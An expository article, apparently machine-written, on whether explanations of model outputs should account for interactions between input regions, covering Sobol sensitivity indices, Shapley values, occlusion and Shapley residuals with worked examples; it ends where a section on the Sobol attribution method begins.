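# Should explanations of a model's output include interactions between input regions?

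## Main effects, interactions and the two sensitivity indices

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. For an image classifier, the scores usually form a heatmap over the image, and for a text classifier they attach to words or sentences. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, mention dozens of such methods from the past decade. These methods typically give each part a single score.

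A list of scores, one per region, fully describes the model's behaviour only when the regions contribute to the output separately, and often they don't. Two patches of a photograph may each be enough for the label "cat", so hiding either one changes nothing, but hiding both loses the label. In the sentence "this kettle never fails", the words "never" and "fails" together are praise, though "fails" alone is a complaint. Statisticians call this interaction, and researchers who design explanations disagree about how to handle it. Some keep one additive score per region. Others include a region's interactions in its score, report each interaction as a separate term, or score groups of regions instead of single ones. The disagreement is easier to follow once you know the mathematics these approaches share, most of which is older than deep learning.

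### Masks and the value function

Masking methods first divide the input into regions, which are pieces that can be masked independently, such as square patches of an image, words or sentences. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) divides each image into an 11-by-11 grid, giving 121 regions. Each region is either visible or masked, so $d$ regions have $2^d$ possible patterns. For 121 regions that is more than $10^{36}$ patterns, too many to run a model on all of them.

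Most image models cannot run on an image with missing pixels, so a masked region must be filled with a baseline. The baseline can be grey or black pixels for an image, or a special mask token for text. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average input over a population, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

We write a mask as a string $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where $x_i = 1$ if region $i$ is visible and $x_i = 0$ if the baseline replaces it. We run the model on the input under mask $x$ and record one number, $f(x)$, usually the score of the class being explained. The function $f$ is called the value function, a term from cooperative game theory, where the regions would be players and $f(x)$ the payoff to the players who take part. With two regions, $f$ has four values: $f(11)$ for the intact input, $f(10)$ and $f(01)$ for the inputs with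 one region visible, and $f(00)$ for the input with both regions masked. Every quantity in the rest of this section is calculated from the values of $f$.

Some methods average over many fillers instead of using one. They may draw the fillers from all the data or only from data that agree with the visible regions. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two averages are equal only when the features are statistically independent. From here on, we assume a single fixed baseline, so $f$ has exactly one value per mask.

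The average and variance of $f$ depend on the mask distribution, which is how often each mask comes up. In the simplest case, each region stays visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others. For images, Fel and colleagues use mask values that range continuously from 0 to 1, so a patch can be partly faded towards the baseline. For text, they round the values and keep a word if its value exceeds 0.5, so a typical draw removes about half the words.

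The decomposition below requires independence. Researchers can meet this requirement by drawing the masks independently, even though neighbouring pixels in the photographs themselves resemble each other closely and cannot be made independent.

### What makes an effect joint

Take two regions. The effect of revealing region 1 is $f(10) - f(00)$ if region 2 stays masked and $f(11) - f(01)$ if region 2 is visible. When these two differences are equal, region 1 makes the same contribution whatever the state of region 2. When they are unequal, the regions interact, and the size of the discrepancy is

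$$f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00).$$

This is the second difference, and it is the same if one starts from region 2. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calculates it slightly differently, by taking the gain from adding both regions at once and subtracting the gain from adding each alone. The remainder is synergy if positive and redundancy if negative.

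Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the kettle sentence a score of 0.5 with "never" and "fails" both masked, 0.4 with only "never" visible, 0.1 with only "fails" visible and 0.9 with both visible. The words lower the score by 0.1 and 0.4 separately but raise it by 0.4 together. The second difference is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is a strong synergy.

Interaction in this sense is unrelated to correlation between the inputs, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) warns against confusing the two. Two patches of blue sky may be nearly identical and still contribute to the output by plain addition. A model of bicycle rentals may respond to wind more on cold days than on warm ones, in which case wind and temperature interact in the model whether or not they are correlated in the weather. The paper's simplest case is the function $3x_1x_2$. To say how strongly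 $x_1$ influences it, one must either fix $x_2$ or average over it.

With more than two regions, the second difference for a pair can itself depend on which other regions are visible. Suppose a model outputs 1 when regions 1, 2 and 3 are all visible and 0 otherwise. The second difference for regions 1 and 2 is then 0 when region 3 is masked and 1 when it is visible. This change is a third difference, and it indicates an interaction of order three. The order of an interaction is the number of regions in it, and a single region's own effect has order one.

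Fumagalli and colleagues write the general form as a discrete derivative. For a set $S$ of regions and a set $T$ of other regions that are already visible,

$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|} f(T \cup L),$$

where $f(T \cup L)$ is the output with exactly the regions in $T$ and $L$ visible. The formula leaves open which $T$ to use. One option is to let $T$ be empty and measure every interaction against a fully masked input; game theorists know the result as the Harsanyi dividend. Another is to let $T$ be all the remaining regions, so that the intact input is the point of reference. Sensitivity analysis, the branch of statistics from which the two indices come, averages over the masks of the remaining regions instead.

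### The Hoeffding decomposition

Averaging gives the following construction. Let $f_\varnothing$ be the mean of $f$ over the mask distribution. The main effect of region $i$ is what the state of that region alone does to the mean:

$$f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_\varnothing.$$

The interaction of regions $i$ and $j$ is what their joint state does beyond that:

$$f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_\varnothing.$$

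Triples follow the same pattern, and so on up: hold a set of regions in a given state, average over the rest, and subtract every effect of a smaller set inside it. Adding everything back together recovers the value function exactly,

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d).$$

This is the Hoeffding decomposition. It has $2^d$ terms and is exact, because the last term is the remainder after subtracting all the others.

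What makes it useful is a property that Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, proves by induction on the size of the set: if the regions vary independently, each effect averages to zero over the states of any one of its own regions. From this it follows that no two different effects are correlated. Take the sets $u$ and $v$ and a region that belongs to $u$ and not to $v$. Averaging over that region's mask turns $f_u$ into zero and leaves $f_v$ as it was, so the mean of their product is zero. (If $u$ lies wholly inside $v$, swap the roles.) With the covariances gone, the variance of the output is a plain sum,

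$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \mathrm{Var}(f_u),$$

and every set of regions owns a definite share of it. Dependent inputs bring the covariances back and spoil the sum.

Owen traces the idea to R. A. Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie, who in 1923 partitioned the variance of experimental results among the factors in the experiment. It is named after Wassily Hoeffding, and the usual reference is his *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), a paper on estimators that average a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. The date is not entirely clear-cut, because Fisher and van Zwet's memoir *Wassily Hoeffding* places the decomposition of an arbitrary function in a 1961 paper that Hoeffding never published. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 by expanding the function in a set of orthogonal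 functions and then grouping the terms by the variables in them.

### The first-order and the total-order index

Sobol' also turned the variance shares into measures of importance, in a Russian paper of 1990 that appeared in English in 1993. The first-order index of region $i$ is the share of its main effect:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

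The total-order index adds the share of every interaction in which the region takes part:

$$S_{Ti} = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $x_{\sim i}$ stands for the states of all regions except $i$. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, introduced this one under the name of "total effect". Credit for it varies somewhat. Owen's article of 2012 gives both measures to Sobol', while Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, say that Homma and Saltelli were the first to use the total version.

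In the right-hand forms of the two definitions, $S_i$ measures how far the expected output moves when we learn only the state of region $i$, and $S_{Ti}$ measures how much uncertainty about the output remains when we learn the state of every region except $i$. Hoyt and Owen give a third form of the total-order index that is convenient for hand calculation and underlies a standard estimator. If we draw a mask, redraw the state of region $i$ alone, and square the change in output, then $S_{Ti}$ is half the average of that square, divided by $\mathrm{Var}(f)$.

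That $S_i$ can never exceed $S_{Ti}$ follows from the sums. The share of the main effect is one of the terms in $S_{Ti}$, all the other terms are variances divided by a variance, and none of these can be negative. Since all the shares together make 1, the whole chain is

$$0 \le S_i \le S_{Ti} \le 1.$$

The gap $S_{Ti} - S_i$ is the combined share of region $i$'s interactions, so the two indices are equal exactly when the region takes part in none. Fel and colleagues illustrate the gap with pictures of cats. On their reading, the eyes matter in isolation but the tufts on the ears matter only when an eye is present, and a map of total-order indices highlights the tufts in a way that a map of first-order indices does not.

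Over all regions, first-order indices sum to at most 1, and to exactly 1 when the value function is additive (has only main effects). Total-order indices sum to at least 1, because a pair's share of the variance is counted for both its members and a triple's share is counted for all three. The sum of the total-order indices is the mean dimension in the title of *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*. It is the average order of the effects, weighted by their variance, and ranges from 1 for an additive function to $d$ for a function that consists of a single interaction among all $d$ inputs.

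In their original use, Sobol' indices describe a model over the whole range of inputs it might receive, and *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) states that they do not provide local explanations, that is, explanations of a single prediction. Fel and colleagues make the indices local by holding one image fixed and varying only its masks, so that $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the model's output across masked copies of that image. The resulting indices describe the image under one particular baseline and mask distribution.

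### The Shapley value

A different rule for scoring regions comes from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Start from the fully masked input and reveal the regions one at a time in some order. Each region receives the change in output at the moment of its arrival. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $d!$ orders, or equivalently

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(T \cup i) - f(T)\bigr].$$

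Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties. The scores add up to $f$ of the full input minus $f$ of the fully masked input (efficiency). Regions that behave identically get the same score (symmetry). A region that never changes the output gets a score of zero (dummy). The scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each function (linearity).

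The Shapley value includes interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a known result that $\phi_i$ equals the region's Harsanyi dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every larger set containing that region (half for a pair, a third for a triple, and so on). The Shapley value is thus a sum of signed quantities in the units of the model's output, whereas the two Sobol' indices are shares of a variance and cannot be negative.

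### Two regions, four functions

With only two regions, all these quantities can be written out in full. Suppose each region is visible independently with probability 1/2, so the four masks are equally likely. We compare four value functions, which are the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$; AND, which is 1 only when both regions are visible; OR, which is 1 when at least one is; and XOR, which is 1 when exactly one is.

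AND can illustrate the full calculation. Its mean is 1/4, and since it takes only the values 0 and 1, its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The expected output is 1/2 with region 1 visible and 0 with region 1 masked, so the main effect of region 1 is +1/4 or −1/4, with variance 1/16. Region 2 has the same main effect. Together the main effects account for 2/16 of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 1/16. Calculating the interaction directly confirms this. At the mask 11 the output is 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. At the other three masks it is −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4, so its variance is 1/16. Hence $S_1$ = (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3 and $S_{T1}$ = (2/16)/(3/16) = 2/3.

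The other three functions go the same way. All four treat the regions alike, so one score per cell is enough.

| Value function | f(00), f(10), f(01), f(11) | First-order index | Total-order index | Second difference | Shapley value | Drop when one region is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1 | 1/2 | 1 |
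| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

A region's first-order index is the fraction of the output's variance that its main effect accounts for. For the average, the two main effects split the variance between them. For OR, the expected output rises from 3/4 to 1 if region 1 is visible and falls to 1/2 if it is masked, so the main effect is the same size as for AND and the index is again 1/3. For XOR, the expected output is 1/2 whether or not region 1 is visible, so the index is zero.

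The total-order index is quickest to compute by redrawing. A redraw changes region 1's state half the time. Under XOR, every such change flips the output, so the mean squared change is 1/2. Half of that is 1/4, which equals the variance of XOR, so the index is 1. Under AND, a change in region 1 affects the output only if region 2 is visible, which reduces the mean squared change to 1/4 and the index to (1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3. Under OR, it affects the output only if region 2 is masked, and the index is again 2/3. The two regions' total-order indices sum to the mean dimension, which is 1 for the average, 4/3 for AND and OR, and 2 for XOR.

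The gap between the indices is wider for larger conjunctions. In the three-region AND of the earlier example, each of the seven effects (three main effects, three pairs and the triple) has a variance of 1/64. A region's first-order index is therefore 1/7, and its total-order index is 4/7 because four of the seven effects include that region.

The second difference measures the interaction in the units of the output and keeps its sign. Under AND, two regions together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects (synergy), and under OR they raise it by less (redundancy). Under XOR, each region alone raises the output by 1 but the pair leaves it unchanged, so the second difference is −2. When all masks are equally likely, the interaction effect at any mask is plus or minus a quarter of the second difference, so its contribution to the output variance is the square of the second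 difference divided by 16. This is 0, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/4 for the four functions. Squaring removes the sign, which is why AND and OR have the same pair of Sobol' indices.

Two regions can arrive in only two orders, so a region's Shapley value is the average of two changes in the output. Under AND, region 1 adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second. Under OR, it adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second. Under the average, it adds 1/2 in either order, so its Shapley value is 1/2 for all three functions. Efficiency holds because the two regions' scores sum to $f(11) - f(00) = 1$. Under XOR, region 1 adds 1 if it arrives first and subtracts 1 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0. It has to be 0 because the two regions are interchangeable and their scores must sum to $f(11) - f(00) = 0$.

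The simplest test is the drop, which measures how far the output falls when we mask one region of the intact input and leave the other visible. For region 1 it is $f(11) - f(01)$, which uses only two of the four entries of the value function. Under AND, masking either region takes the output from 1 to 0, so the drop is 1 for each region. Under OR, the other region keeps the output at 1, so the drop is 0 for each region, although masking both would lower the output to 0. Under XOR, the output is 0 for the intact input and 1 when one region is masked, so the drop is −1.

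## The case for one additive score per region, and what such scores miss

An additive attribution gives each region one number, which is read as that region's part of a sum. An image cut into 121 patches needs 121 numbers, and a single heatmap can show them all on the image. The same image has 7,260 pairs of patches, and a photograph has no obvious place to show a number for each pair. Additive scores also take little computation, because estimating few unknowns requires few runs of the model.

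The best-known methods of this kind are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). LIME masks regions at random, runs the model on each masked copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP reports Shapley values, and its general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, also uses a weighted linear regression. Sarpong and Commey list KernelSHAP among several cases where methods that look different compute the same quantity. Researchers have since applied linear fits to language models. ContextCite (2024), for example, fits a sparse linear model to find which sentences in a supplied context an answer depends on.

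### Axioms and least squares

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, say people defend Shapley-based scores on two grounds: their mathematical properties and their fit to the purposes of explanation. The first ground is Shapley's uniqueness theorem, which says that only one way of giving each region a single score satisfies the dummy, symmetry, efficiency and linearity properties. To prove it, take a value function that equals $c$ when every region in some set $S$ is visible and 0 otherwise. The dummy property gives regions outside $S$ a score of zero. Symmetry gives the regions in $S$ equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores sum to $c$, so each is $c/|S|$. Every value function is a constant plus a sum of such pieces, one for each Harsanyi dividend, so linearity fixes all the scores.

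Even if the theorem holds, its four properties may not be relevant to explanation. Symmetry, for example, requires an equal split of every interaction, whatever the model does. In the kettle sentence, "never" and "fails" have a joint dividend of 0.9, so each word gets 0.45.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that axioms of this kind are too restrictive. Their theorem applies to twice-differentiable models on $[0,1]^d$ and attribution methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity and a version of the dummy property. They also assume that the scores change by at most $L$ times the change in the model. The scores then equal the gradient at any chosen point, multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder of length at most $LdM/2$, where $M$ is the largest norm of the model's matrix of second derivatives. All such methods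 therefore nearly agree on nearly linear models, which need the least explaining. When interactions are strong, the mixed second derivatives are large and the bound allows the methods to disagree widely.

The least-squares argument makes no appeal to fairness. Suppose that regions are masked independently, and look for the function of the form "constant plus one term per region" that has the smallest mean squared error. In the Hoeffding decomposition every interaction is uncorrelated with every function of a single region, so no additive term can reduce the error that the interactions cause. The best additive fit is therefore

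$$g(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

and it explains a share $R^2 = \sum_i S_i$ of the output's variance. No other additive explanation does better under that mask distribution, and the fit comes with a measure of its own failure. With all masks equally likely, $R^2$ is 1 for the average of two regions, 2/3 for AND and for OR, and 0 for XOR.

The best additive fit depends on the mask distribution. KernelSHAP gives a mask with $k$ of $d$ regions visible the weight $(d-1)/\bigl[\binom{d}{k}k(d-k)\bigr]$, which is largest for masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. The weight is infinite for the intact and the fully masked input, so the fit has to match the model exactly on both. For the three-region AND, KernelSHAP gives each region a score of 1/3, while least squares over equally likely masks gives 1/4.

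### Three quantities called "first-order"

People use "first-order" for the first-order index, for the drop in output when one region is removed from the full input (occlusion), and for the Shapley value. The kettle sentence shows how much these three values can differ. Its score was 0.5 with both words masked, 0.4 with only "never" visible, 0.1 with only "fails" visible, and 0.9 with both visible.

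| Quantity | "never" | "fails" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index (all masks equally likely) | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Drop under occlusion | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Only the first-order index depends on main effects alone, because interactions average to zero over the masks of the other regions. Here the interaction accounts for the remaining 62% of the variance, and neither word's first-order index includes it.

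Occlusion measures the effect of removing a region only when all the other regions are visible. It therefore credits the region with its own Harsanyi dividend plus the full dividend of every larger set that contains it. Occlusion counts the joint dividend of 0.9 twice, once for each word, so the two drops sum to 1.3 even though the whole phrase raises the score by only 0.4. The Shapley value splits the 0.9 equally between the two words, so its scores sum to the correct total, but each score still includes half of the interaction.

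With two regions and equally likely masks, a region's Shapley value equals the change in mean output when that region goes from masked to visible, so it is easy to mistake for a main effect. The two can differ under another mask distribution. If each word stays visible nine times out of ten, revealing "never" raises the mean output by 0.71, but its Shapley value is still 0.35.

A region's main effect can also differ from its effect when revealed alone. Revealing only "never" lowers the score by 0.1. Its main effect is positive because half of the masks leave "fails" visible, and in those masks revealing "never" raises the score by 0.8.

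In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) write that measures of main effects undercount a feature's impact, while measures of total effects overcount it. Shapley values and linear fits fall between these extremes, distributing the interactions in some way. They argue that neither extreme is the right allocation and that no unique additive explanation perfectly characterises a non-additive model.

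### What the scores lose, and the replies

First, additive scores don't show how regions act together. AND, OR and the average of two regions all give each region a Shapley value of 1/2, but their dividends differ. AND has a single dividend of 1 for the pair. OR has a dividend of 1 for each region and −1 for the pair. The average has a dividend of 1/2 for each region and none for the pair. Covering one region would remove all of the output for AND, none of it for OR and half of it for the average.

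A defender can reply that the Shapley value was never meant to predict the effect of covering a patch. It divides a total among contributors, and in all three cases the contributors are interchangeable, so equal shares are correct. This is a fair account of the mathematics, but users may not read the scores that way. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) points to existing evidence that users misunderstand what Shapley values represent and what they can do with them. The paper compares the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean zero. Every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models, but in the second model, a small increase in $x_2$ moves the output twice as far as the same increase in $x_1$.

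Additive scores miss more for XOR, because both of its regions score zero. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which this matters. An admissions model computes $g + d - 2gd$, where $g$ is −1 for a male applicant and 1 otherwise, and $d$ is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. It admits anyone whose result is positive. A woman who applies to the department with $d = 1$ has a result of 0, so the model rejects her. A man who applies there has a result of 2 and gets in. If gender and department are independent with mean zero, both get a Shapley value of 0 for the woman. The four values of the game behind her scores are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same as in the XOR row of the two-region table.

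Shapley values explain how an output differs from a reference value. Her output equals the average, which is the reference here, so two zeros are correct. But the zeros are misleading for an auditor who asks whether gender affected the decision, because that question requires a comparison with the male applicant.

Occlusion scores both regions of an OR at zero. In the photograph where either of two patches suffices for "cat", masking one patch leaves the output unchanged, so both get a zero. Those scores are correct for the test performed, and this is a weakness of occlusion more than of additive scores in general, since the Shapley value gives each patch 1/2. But computing that value requires running the model on inputs with more of the image masked, and those look less like its training data.

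A fourth loss occurs when a region raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. "Fails" lowers the kettle sentence's score by 0.4 when "never" is masked and raises it by 0.5 when "never" is visible, for an average of 0.05. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, knowing the light level raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value of light is therefore −0.04, which makes light look irrelevant on a chart. The number is defensible as an average, but users need some way to tell whether a score near zero means that a region has little effect in any context or that its effects cancel out.

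### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose a diagnostic for this purpose. Picture every set of visible regions as a corner of a $d$-dimensional cube, with an edge from each set to every set that has one region more. Subtract the output with nothing visible, so that $v(\varnothing) = 0$, and label each edge with the change in $v$ along it. This labelling is the gradient $\nabla v$. Now keep the labels on the edges where region $i$ arrives, and set all other labels to zero. The result is the partial gradient $\nabla_i v$. Let $v_i$ be the function on the corners, with $v_i(\varnothing) = 0$, whose own gradient comes closest to $\nabla_i v$ in the least-squares sense. The Shapley residual of region $i$ is what remains:

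$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

The construction comes from Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst, who showed that $v_i$ equals the Shapley value of region $i$ when all regions are visible. Solving one least-squares problem therefore gives both the region's score and the part of its behaviour that the score cannot represent.

The residual of region $i$ is zero exactly when the region adds the same amount to every set it joins, and all $d$ residuals are zero exactly when the value function is additive. The residual of a set is the sum of its members' residuals, and it is zero exactly when the set as a whole does not interact with the regions outside it. For example, in $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the residual of $x_1$ is zero. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero, but the residual of the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is zero, so the two features interact only with each other.

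For two regions, the length of each region's residual is half the absolute value of the second difference, so it is 0 for the average, 1/2 for AND and for OR, and 1 for XOR. In the kettle sentence it is 0.45 for each word, much larger than the score of 0.05 for "fails", which is a clear sign that the score misses an interaction. The length does not distinguish synergy from redundancy, because AND and OR give the same value.

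A residual detects different things depending on how the value function fills in missing features. If the filled-in values don't depend on the visible features, as in KernelSHAP, an additive model always has zero residuals. If they come from data that match the visible features, correlation in the data produces residuals even for a linear model. For example, if the model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and its two features are standard normal with positive correlation $\alpha$, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and both residuals have length $2\alpha$.

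The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, which is far too few for an image with 121 patches.

### Bounds on the error

No set of additive scores can reproduce a product of features exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large the error must be. The proofs use binary features, an input of all ones, and a baseline of all zeros. For each set $S$ of features, the error is the absolute difference between $c_S$, the drop in output when those features are deleted, and $\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i$, the sum of their scores. The total deletion error is the sum of these errors over all $2^d$ sets, where $d$ is the number of features.

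Their theorem for the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$ gives a lower bound on this total through linear programming. In slightly simpler notation, every choice of scores satisfies

$$\sum_S \Bigl|c_S - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i\Bigr| \;\ge\; \sum_S w_S\,c_S,$$

where the $w_S$ are any weights between −1 and 1 such that, for each feature, the weights of all the sets containing it sum to zero. That condition makes the scores cancel out of the weighted sum, so no choice of scores can affect the right-hand side. For two features, every non-empty deletion lowers the output by 1. Weights of 1 on each single feature and −1 on the pair satisfy the condition, and the bound is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The best weights give the exact minimum.

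A second theorem gives a bound of the same kind for the insertion error, which compares scores with the rise in output when features are added to the all-zero baseline. The theorem applies to a sum of two products over features split into three equal blocks. The first product uses the first and second blocks, and the second uses the second and third. The paper describes these results as limits for "highly correlated features", but the theorems involve no data distribution, and the difficulty comes from multiplying the features together.

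You et al. computed the minimum totals for $d$ from 2 to 20 and found that an exponential curve fits them well. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues, but this is not part of either theorem. For a product with an even number of features, the minimum total deletion error can be worked out directly as $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, which is 5 for four features and 184,755 for twenty.

These totals grow largely because the number of sets doubles with each new feature. The minimum error per set (the total divided by $2^d$) falls from 0.31 with four features to 0.18 with twenty. So the growing total does not show that additive scores become worse for a typical mask.

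For a single product, the paper proves that scoring every feature zero gives a total insertion error of 1, because the product is 0 on every set except the full one. For the sum of two products, zero scores give a total of $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$, which for 18 features is 128 over 262,144 sets. An explanation can therefore assign zero to the features that jointly produce the entire output and still have almost no insertion error on average. Any claim about the size of an additive explanation's error has to specify which masks it counts and how it weights them.

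### How often additive explanations mislead

*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) was an early attempt to measure how common the problem is. Its opening example is a random forest trained on *Titanic* passengers, which gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. The paper's additive method, Break Down, fixes the features one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. Travelling in second class contributes −0.07 if it is fixed before age and +0.48 if it is fixed after. LIME gives the boy's age a score of −0.16, and SHAP gives it +0.41.

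For the benchmark, they trained four models on each of 28 tabular data sets with two-class labels: a random forest and three gradient-boosted ensembles with maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. They explained 50 predictions per model, 5,600 in all, with iBreakDown, a version of the method that can report pairs of features. It ranks single features by their separate effects and pairs by the surplus beyond those effects, then works down the list. A pair enters the explanation only if it ranks above both of its members.

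| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction (of 1,400) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |

The paper concludes that the method found interactions in the majority of explanations, but its detailed results show them in 2,036 of 5,600, or 36%. Under the ranking rule, an interaction counts only if it outweighs the separate effects of the features involved. That is a strict requirement, but there is no minimum size, so two nearly irrelevant features can qualify.

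The bottom row is the most puzzling because trees of depth 1 should give an additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute its interactions to correlations in the data. But iBreakDown's algorithm appears to simply overwrite feature values, and if it does, an additive function has no surplus for any pair, even when features are correlated. The output scale is a more likely source. Boosted classifiers of this type are usually additive in the log-odds, and converting log-odds to probabilities creates interactions. Whatever the cause, it may also explain some of the interactions in the other rows. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because it covers tree ensembles on small tables and includes no images or text.

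Oh (2026) repeats this complaint in *Beyond feature attribution*, arguing that SHAP and LIME absorb interactions into the scores of individual features, so users may think the model evaluates each feature independently. In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh attributes most of smoking's importance to its combination with other features such as age and body mass. The argument is correct as a description of Shapley values.

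As a remedy, Oh proposes localized CBFI (case-based feature importance) to separate main effects from interactions, but it does not isolate main effects as statisticians define them. It defines a feature's main effect as the prediction minus the average prediction after shuffling that feature's values. This is occlusion with random fillers, and it includes every interaction involving the feature. With a single fixed baseline, each region of an AND would get a "main effect" of 1. The interaction formula would then give −1, which is the second difference with its sign reversed, although Oh interprets positive values as synergy.

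In Oh's synthetic XOR test, the reported main effects are below 0.01. But on any single input, the formula gives +1/2 or −1/2 if the shuffled values are equally often 0 and 1. Averaging these positive and negative values over many inputs would give results near zero. The same kind of cancellation hides the effect of "fails" in an additive score.

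## The case for one score that includes interactions: total-order indices

The total-order index averages squared changes in the output, which cannot cancel as signed changes can, so a region that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others still gets a high score. In the kettle sentence, "fails" has a Shapley value of 0.05, but with all masks equally likely its total-order index is 0.63, and that of "never" is 0.99. The explanation is still one number per region and fits on a heatmap, but unlike Shapley values, the numbers don't add up to the total being explained.

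### Regions that matter only together

Total-order indices differ most from first-order indices when a model needs several regions at once. Suppose the output is 1 when $k$ particular regions are all visible and 0 otherwise, and each region stays visible half the time. The output is then 1 with probability $2^{-k}$, so its variance is $2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})$. The expected output is $2^{-(k-1)}$ with region $i$ visible and 0 with region $i$ masked. The main effect is therefore plus or minus $2^{-k}$, with variance $4^{-k}$, and

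$$S_i = \frac{4^{-k}}{2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})} = \frac{1}{2^k-1}.$$

For the total-order index, we hold all the other regions fixed. Region $i$ affects the output only if the other $k-1$ regions are visible, which happens with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$. The output is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4, and

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{2^{-(k-1)}\cdot\frac14}{2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})} = \frac{2^{k-1}}{2^k-1}.$$

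| Regions needed | First-order index of each | Total-order index of each | Share of variance from main effects | Masks that show all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 67% | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 43% | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.516 | 16% | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 1% | 1 in 1,024 |

If no other region affects the output, the ten regions still rank first despite their tiny first-order indices, because every other region's index is exactly 0. The ranking goes wrong when another region has a small effect of its own. Suppose an eleventh region adds 0.01 to the output whenever it is visible. With all other regions visible, masking the eleventh lowers the output from 1.01 to 1.00, while masking any of the ten lowers it to 0.01. Yet the eleventh region's first-order index is 26 times as large as that of each of the ten. Total-order indices reverse the ranking,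 with each of the ten about 20 times as high as the eleventh.

The last column of the table shows a practical limit. With 32 random masks, a model that needs ten regions will output 0 on every mask about 97% of the time, which gives no information about either index. Hiding fewer regions would help, but it also changes the indices. If each region stays visible nine times out of ten, more than a third of the masks show all ten regions, and the indices become about 0.06 and 0.15.

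### The Sobol attribution method

Fel and colleagues turned these indices into a black-box method for explaining image classifiers. The method needs only the classifier's outputs.

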